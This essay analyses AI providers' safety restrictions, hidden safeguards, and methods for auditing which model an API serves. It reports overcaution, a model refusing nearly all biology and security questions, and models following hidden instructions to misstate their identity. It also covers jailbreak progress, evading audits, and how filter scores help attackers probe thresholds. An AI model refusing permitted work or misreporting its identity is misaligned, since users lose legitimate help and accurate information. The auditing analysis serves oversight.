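Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines the results of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had considered the two models equal, partly because they looked at tests of an early version of Mythos Preview that its partners never received.

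Most of those benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262% above their 2025 level. But Project Glasswing had also paid for far more searching, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

Two smaller tests support that doubt. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked networking program, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it beat earlier tools. The security firm AISLE found that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) explains that AISLE gave its models the relevant pieces of code, whereas Mythos had searched whole programs.

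The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's claim well for exploiting flaws and less clearly for finding them. This suggests the danger wasn't invented, but it doesn't show that withholding the model was necessary, because an attack on an undefended network is weak evidence of how much damage criminals would have done to real ones.

### What the public eventually got

Mythos-class models did go on sale two months after the warning, as Marcus says, but Anthropic had said in April that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview but eventually wanted users to deploy "Mythos-class models at scale", according to a statement quoted by the AI vendor WaveSpeedAI. Fable 5 came with classifiers that blocked the hacking ability the warning was about. Anthropic still sells the unrestricted version, now Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organisations. OpenAI, by contrast, published GPT-2, the same model it had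 called risky.

The best evidence that danger was a real reason for the restrictions is that Anthropic blocked exploits in particular and kept the restrictions after the launch. If it had only been short of computing power, it could have limited how much people used the model, whatever they used it for. If it had only wanted publicity, it could have pleased customers by dropping the restrictions after the launch.

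Computing power probably affected the timing and the terms. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra until it had enough capacity. The 60% price cut suggests that the new model was cheaper to run, though Anthropic might also have accepted a smaller profit. The events of June don't rule out a shortage of computing power as one of the reasons in April, since Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale.

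Anthropic's interest in publicity explains how it presented the restricted release better than it explains the decision to restrict the model. Anthropic could have given the model to defenders without a dramatic announcement, though some announcement was hard to avoid because a data leak had revealed the model in March and a programme with 50 partners would not have stayed secret for long.

The White House's objections are weak evidence either way, because officials may have had their own information or may have believed what Anthropic told them. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* cites a Wall Street Journal source who also worried that more users would leave the government too little computing power. Anthropic denied this.

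### Which version gets the score

Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 listed scientific research among the model's strengths, but all its biology examples came from Mythos 5, a different configuration. Anthropic's protein designers sped up parts of their work about tenfold with Mythos 5, and its scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. For a biologist who bought Fable 5 that day, Opus 4.8 would have answered most requests for such work.

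To show that Fable 5 was safe, the same post gave results from a mode that blocked flagged requests outright. In that mode, the model made no progress on hacking tests, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. In the apps, Opus 4.8, which has some hacking ability, would by default have answered the flagged requests instead. Anthropic labelled the results correctly and disclosed the biology fallback further down the page. Someone who skimmed the post could still conclude that one product had both Mythos 5's scientific ability and the blocked version's harmlessness.

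The current product page for Mythos 5.2 has a similar mixture. Its benchmark table covers 14 tests under the heading Fable 5.2. For ten of them, it gives only Fable 5.2's score with safeguards on. For another, in scientific computing, it gives both versions, which are less than a point apart. For the remaining three, two in cybersecurity and one in protein design, it gives only the score of Mythos 5.2:

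| Test | Score under "Fable 5.2" | Score under "Opus 5.5" |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (planning and carrying out cyberattacks) | 76.3%, from Mythos 5.2 | 67.6%, without safeguards |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known flaws) | 89.6%, from Mythos 5.2 | 81.3%, without safeguards |
| Protein design | 85.1%, from Mythos 5.2 | 82.6%, without safeguards |

Anthropic marks these exceptions in the table, and comparing unrestricted models is reasonable for showing what the underlying models can do. But the three tests with no Fable 5.2 score are in the fields where its safeguards probably matter most. Customers also can't work out the missing scores from the rest of the table, because it doesn't include Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, the models that take over from Fable 5.2 in cybersecurity and biology. The most useful number for a customer choosing between Fable 5.2 and a competitor would be the whole system's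 score, including fallbacks.

In June, outside evaluators had to decide how to score questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered instead. The testing company Vals AI published Fable 5's scores both ways, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8's answers counted and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. This moved it from second place to 94th. About 38 percentage points of the higher score apparently came from correct answers by Opus 4.8, the cheaper model.

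Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the company's overall index with fallbacks and 74.92% without them, so a customer who looked only at the index would conclude that the safeguards made almost no difference.

### An average session and a biologist's session

Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions hides the same kind of difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that biologists and security workers account for 3% of sessions and that 90% of their sessions have a fallback. If the rate for everyone else is 2%, the average is

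0.03 × 90% + 0.97 × 2% ≈ 4.6%

A provider could truthfully advertise a refusal rate below 5% even to a biologist whose requests its model refuses 90% of the time. A biologist using Fable 5 might have faced a rate that high, since Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, evaluators found that it refused about 35%.

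An average can also improve because the worst-affected customers leave. If every biologist and security worker in the example stopped using the model, the rate would drop from 4.6% to 2% even though the classifier had not changed. A provider could avoid this distortion by publishing the rate for each field and following the same group of customers over time.

Anthropic acknowledged that some professionals would be worse off. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, said at launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and might reroute legitimate scientific or security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But Anthropic gave a number only for the average user, and readers are more likely to remember and repeat a number.

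Providers have even more room to present false-positive rates favourably. When harmful requests are rare, a provider can truthfully advertise a 1% false-positive rate even if nearly everything it blocks is harmless. It can also choose what counts as an error, as Anthropic did when it included the effect of a looser policy in Fable 5.1's 60% drop in false positives.

### Selling permission instead of caution

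OpenAI has promoted its models both as dangerous and as permissive. Schneier on Security notes that, soon after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI also withheld a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber from the public as too dangerous. A month later, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly as more permissive. This was a modest claim for sales material, since it offered vetted customers fewer refusals rather than a much stronger model. It also made looser restrictions a privilege that customers had to qualify for.

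Elon Musk's company xAI has marketed its chatbot Grok to the general public as less restricted. When it introduced Grok in November 2023, it promised answers to "spicy" questions that most other AI systems reject. The August 2025 model card for Grok 4 describes filters that block requests related to biological and chemical weapons. A chatbot can answer rude questions and still refuse to help with weapons, but a customer who saw only the marketing wouldn't know which requests it blocks.

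A company with xAI's image has little commercial reason to draw attention to filters on its models, while Anthropic has good reason to publicise its own. How much a provider says about its restrictions is therefore a poor guide to how many it has. Running the same tests on both companies' products would be a better guide, as long as the tests covered harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

### Interested claims can be true

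A provider's safety claims can be true even when they help its marketing. Anthropic benefited from saying that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, and AISI and Epoch AI found that it was. The critics also have commercial interests, since OpenAI competes with Anthropic and AISLE sells AI security tools.

Honest reporting can also help a provider's reputation and sales. Security teams and governments buy these models repeatedly and test them, so a provider that exaggerates risks losing their trust. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. These admissions made its other claims easier to believe.

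The risk to a company's reputation discourages false claims only when someone can check them, and some errors do more harm than others. If Anthropic had said Mythos Preview was harmless and it had then been used in a major attack, Anthropic's reputation would have suffered severely. A false warning carries less risk. Martin observes in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* that organisations rarely suffer commercially "by predicting calamity". If no attack follows, the company can credit its own caution, and outsiders cannot check what would have happened without it.

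## Disclosure and outside checks

Users can check some of a provider's claims if the provider tells them that a restriction exists, what it covers, when it took effect, which model answered, what they paid and how to contest a mistake. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cover these points unevenly in their current documentation.

### What the providers tell users

| What a user might want to know | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
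|---|---|---|---|
| What the restriction covers | Lists subjects for each model, with examples | Names cybersecurity and biology, with few examples | Lists adjustable filters and some fixed ones |
| Whether it took effect | App notice; API stop reason with a category | Notice of an extra check; API error | API error with a code |
| Which model answered | Label in the apps; name in the API response | Notice and request logs when Codex reroutes a request | Model version in the API response |
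| What a blocked request costs | Published for each category | Not covered in its guides to these checks | Not covered in its safety guide |
| How to contest a block | Feedback button; vetting programmes for some professionals | Feedback button or support request | Not covered in its safety guide |

Anthropic gives developers the most detail about blocked requests. A blocked request returns a short explanation and one of five categories, or a blank category if none fits. If a fallback model answers, the response lists every attempt with its model and token count.

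Developers can still record the wrong model as the source of an answer. When an answer arrives piece by piece, the first piece names the model the developer requested. If a classifier interrupts partway and another model finishes the answer, the second model's name appears only later in the response. Later messages that go straight to the weaker model also lack the usual marker of a switch, so developers have to check the model name on every response.

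OpenAI's methods differ by product and subject. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a user may see a notice while the system runs another check, and that the notice doesn't mean the user broke a rule. For API customers, *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code, "cyber_policy", and a seven-day loss of access to the model. Customers can ask support to restore access sooner.

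A mistaken block over biology or chemistry can be harder to reverse. Developers can give OpenAI an identifier for each of their users, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the developer's whole company. But OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so someone blocked by mistake in another company's app may have no effective appeal.

Google's *Safety settings* mostly covers other subjects, such as harassment and hate speech. These filters are off by default in recent models. Developers can adjust them, but not the protections against harms such as child abuse. Google's *Safety and content filters*, the guide for its cloud customers, includes the codes "OTHER" and "BLOCKED_REASON_UNSPECIFIED", which show that something was blocked but not why. Google's *GenerateContentResponse* lists a field for the model version that produced the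 answer.

All these notices and names come from the provider, so they help only if the provider reports accurately. Even an accurate model name would not have revealed the hidden safeguard of June 2026, because Fable 5 itself wrote the weakened answers.

### Checking which model is answering

Users sometimes discover on their own that a provider has switched them to a different model. In September 2025, ChatGPT began sending emotionally or legally sensitive conversations to a more cautious model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes complaints from people who had paid to choose their model. A self-published report, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, identified one destination as "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model that OpenAI had not documented.

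Asking a model to identify itself is a poor way to check which model a provider is serving. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models often identified their model family correctly but gave reliable details about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. Models also usually followed a hidden instruction to claim another identity.

A statistical test compares the answers instead. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for models with public weights, which an auditor can run independently as a reference. The test has five steps:

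1. Choose a set of prompts, and collect several answers to each from the API and from the reference copy, with the same settings.
2. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. Call this count *k*.
3. Average *k* over pairs from the reference, pairs from the API, and mixed pairs with one answer from each.
4. Combine the averages into a distance, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

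   MMD² = E[k(ref, ref′)] + E[k(API, API′)] − 2 · E[k(ref, API)]

5. Shuffle the labels "reference" and "API" among the answers many times and recompute the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, conclude that the two sources differ.

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two API answers. If a reference answer and an API answer also match at 12 on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, as it should be if the same model produced both. If they match at only 9, the distance is 6, and shuffling shows whether chance could easily produce a value that large.

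Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each check cost less than $1. But a difference doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model. Cai and colleagues warn that ordinary software differences can also produce large distances between outputs, even with a reputable provider.

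*API-TAIL* (2026) reduces that problem with a test that measures how unlikely each answer would be from the advertised model, adjusts for the provider's settings, and counts the answers that remain very unlikely. The auditor sets the alarm threshold by running the advertised model under many legitimate settings. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 apparently honest services.

The table shows how often each test detected a change. The substitutions in the last three rows were random, so they affected all subjects equally.

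| Study | What the API served | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | An altered model for every request | 77.4% (median), with about 250 answers |
| Cai and colleagues | A compressed model for 20% of requests | About 5%, no better than chance |
| *API-TAIL* | Another model for 10% of requests | 99% (median), with 200 answers |
| *API-TAIL* | Another model for 5% of requests | 55% (median), with 200 answers |

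The medians for *API-TAIL* don't reflect some of its failures. In one setting, it never detected a 10% substitution by an older model of the same family and size. But adapted versions of two earlier tests, including the MMD test, detected none of the 10% substitutions in *API-TAIL*'s main comparison.

The MMD test is poor at detecting partial substitution because, if a random share ρ of the answers comes from another model, the squared distance is only ρ² times what it would be if that model gave every answer. When the share is 20%, the squared distance is 4% of its value under full substitution.

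### Looking for a rare restriction

Restrictions on particular subjects are often much rarer than these substitutions. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An auditor who sent 10,000 requests that resembled this traffic would trigger it about three times:

10,000 × 0.0003 = 3

There is a 5% chance that none of the requests would trigger it. The three weakened answers would also have to be unusual enough to flag. If the scores in *API-TAIL* followed a normal curve, about 13 of 10,000 ordinary answers would be flagged, give or take about four. Even if all three weakened answers were flagged too, the increase would be too small to distinguish from that variation.

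The MMD test would do worse because it uses few prompts. With 25 random prompts, there is a 99% chance that none would concern the restricted subject. Collecting more answers to the same prompts would not help, because the API would treat all of those prompts normally.

These tests also need a trustworthy reference. Outsiders don't have the weights of Fable 5 or GPT-6, but they can compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a cheap way to monitor services for changes. But if a restriction was there from the first day, there are no earlier unrestricted answers to compare, and an ordinary update can look like a new restriction.

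### Paired tests on the suspected subject

An auditor who suspects that a provider is weakening answers on a particular subject can limit the test to that subject. If the subject is Lisp, 200 Lisp tasks are far more informative than 10,000 random requests. The auditor also needs a baseline, such as the same model accessed through a vetted account with fewer restrictions, and should give both versions the same tasks.

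Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain how to analyse the results. Tasks on which both versions succeed or both fail provide no evidence of a difference, so the test uses only the disagreements. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the baseline solves, and *c* the number that only the suspected version solves. If the two are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, and the probability of at least *b* losses for the suspected version is

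p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed from k = b to k = b + c

where C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the disagreements.

Suppose that the baseline solves 140 of the 200 Lisp tasks and the suspected version solves 126. Of the 30 tasks that only one of them solves, the baseline solves 22 and the suspected version solves 8. The probability of a split at least this lopsided by chance is about 0.8%, which is good evidence of a difference. If the auditor had compared only the totals of 70% and 63%, without matching the results task by task, the probability would have been about 7%, which is much weaker evidence.

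Repeating the comparison with Python tasks of similar difficulty would help rule out a setting that uses less compute or a software fault. But even a drop only on Lisp tasks wouldn't show that the provider caused it deliberately.

Finding a baseline is the main difficulty for people without vetted access. They could disguise the subject, for example by renaming Lisp's commands and explaining the new names in the prompt. If the model does better on the disguised tasks, the word "Lisp" or familiar code is probably lowering its performance. But the disguise makes the tasks harder, so a small restriction could go unnoticed.

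A dishonest provider can also try to recognise the audit. Cai and colleagues describe a system that sends well-known test questions to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. For this reason, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Auditors so have to write new tasks and keep them private, which makes repeated checks more expensive.

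### What secure hardware could prove

Some chips can run software in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that even the computer's operator can't secretly alter. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded, then signs the fingerprint with a key built into the hardware. A user can compare this fingerprint with one the provider has published, without seeing the weights.

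Running a model this way need not slow it down much. When Cai and colleagues tested a small Llama model on one chip with 64 simultaneous requests, it produced about 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to produce the first token. The larger obstacle is that providers have to adopt the system and users have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

A matching fingerprint would show that the provider is running the same files as before, but not what those files do. If the published version contained a hidden rule to weaken Lisp answers, the fingerprint would still match. The method would work best with an audit, in which an auditor inspects the weights, classifiers, routing rules and hidden prompts. The hardware would then prove that the provider still uses the inspected version. Any part left outside the fingerprint could still change without notice.

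### Claims that need privileged access

Only someone with access to a provider's records can check how often a restriction takes effect. Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% or its claim that fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. They also can't check whether false alarms are rare in the categories where Anthropic charges for blocked requests. An auditor with access to the internal logs could find the affected 0.03% without a statistical test, because the system presumably records each time a safeguard activates.

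Checking other claims requires access to the model itself. Testing a helpful-only version shows which abilities the safeguards withhold, and inspecting the weights could confirm that Fable and Mythos share them. To check a claim about data filtering, an auditor would need the training data or a record of what the developer removed.

Government institutes have received some of this access, mainly to test how well safeguards resist attack. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI did this with Fable 5. Anthropic has since promised US government partners earlier access to models and safeguards when a model substantially advances abilities relevant to national security. It also promised to provide staff to work alongside the testers, computing power for their research, and new safeguards to test after a serious jailbreak.

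This testing should help find safeguards that are too weak, but it is less likely to reveal ones that are too broad or hidden from users. A team that tests whether Fable 5 will write an exploit has little reason to check whether it gives poor advice on training a language model. Users also benefit less if the testers keep their results private.

Hired auditors could examine more than security. The contractors whose work Anthropic has described have mostly tried to break its safeguards, which doesn't require access to logs or routing rules. The White House accord will soon require signatories to have auditors, but its published milestones don't set a minimum level of access. An auditor who sees only a provider's written policies could confirm that a rule exists, but not whether the system follows it.

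### What the rules require

The main rules on frontier AI mostly concern what a provider publishes about a model or reports to a regulator. None of them clearly requires a provider to tell a user that it has weakened a particular answer.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Its signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, including the measures they take against severe risks. The office should therefore learn of a hidden restriction if the provider uses it as one of those measures. The public may get only a summary, from which the provider can remove sensitive details. The code also calls for giving some independent evaluators free access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, which would help them detect withheld abilities.

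The EU's AI Act, which is binding, comes closer to requiring disclosure to customers. It requires providers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A deliberate drop in quality on one subject seems to count as a limitation. But a general statement in the documentation would probably meet this requirement, which doesn't cover everyone who uses a chatbot.

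California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must include any "generally applicable restrictions" on the model's use, which might cover a restriction on a whole subject but could also mean only the terms of service. Large developers also have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and may not make materially misleading statements about them. They can leave out details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but have to explain why. Anthropic's original system card described its hidden safeguard, which would probably have satisfied a duty to publish the restriction, but users still couldn't have told which answers the safeguard affected.

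New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but has a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting serious safety incidents. Like California's law, it probably requires some disclosure about the model but no notice with each answer. A safeguard that works as intended would not normally count as an incident.

Consumer-deception law could go further. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and affect their decisions. If a provider advertises its best model but deliberately gives some paying customers worse answers without telling them, those customers have a plausible complaint. The provider could reply that it disclosed the practice in its system card, but this might not be enough, because the FTC has long held that fine print doesn't correct a misleading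 main message. The law doesn't specifically require a notice with each answer, but providing one would be the safest way to comply.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has less legal force. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls it nonbinding. The six signatories, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. An independent committee of each company's board should aim to review compliance by the same date.

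These milestones do not require a company to tell users about a hidden restriction. The controls focus on whether models stay aligned and do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor might discover a hidden restriction, but would have to tell only the company unless the auditor's contract or another rule required publication.

### What a provider has reason to keep secret

Some secrecy makes restrictions more effective. If a provider published its classifier's training examples and exact threshold, attackers could build a copy and test wording on it until something got through. Detailed feedback also helps attackers. Google's cloud service can return a harm score for blocked content, such as 0.954, which shows whether a change of wording moved it closer to the threshold. Scores are useful for adjusting a hate-speech filter, but returning them would be reckless for a filter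 that blocks help with biological weapons. Anthropic returns a category without a score, so honest users can see what went wrong while attackers learn much less.

A provider also has reason to hide details of a jailbreak until it has fixed the problem, and to protect customers' conversations from auditors who don't need to read them. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to withhold information. It may justify hiding a classifier's design, but a competitor learns little from the share of biology requests the classifier blocks.

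These reasons apply mostly to how a restriction works, and much less to its existence, its subject or the way to appeal. The notice is the hardest case because it also informs attackers. A provider could delay the notice only for accounts that show strong signs of an attack. An outside auditor could then check how many accounts are affected by the delay and how many of them turn out to belong to innocent users.
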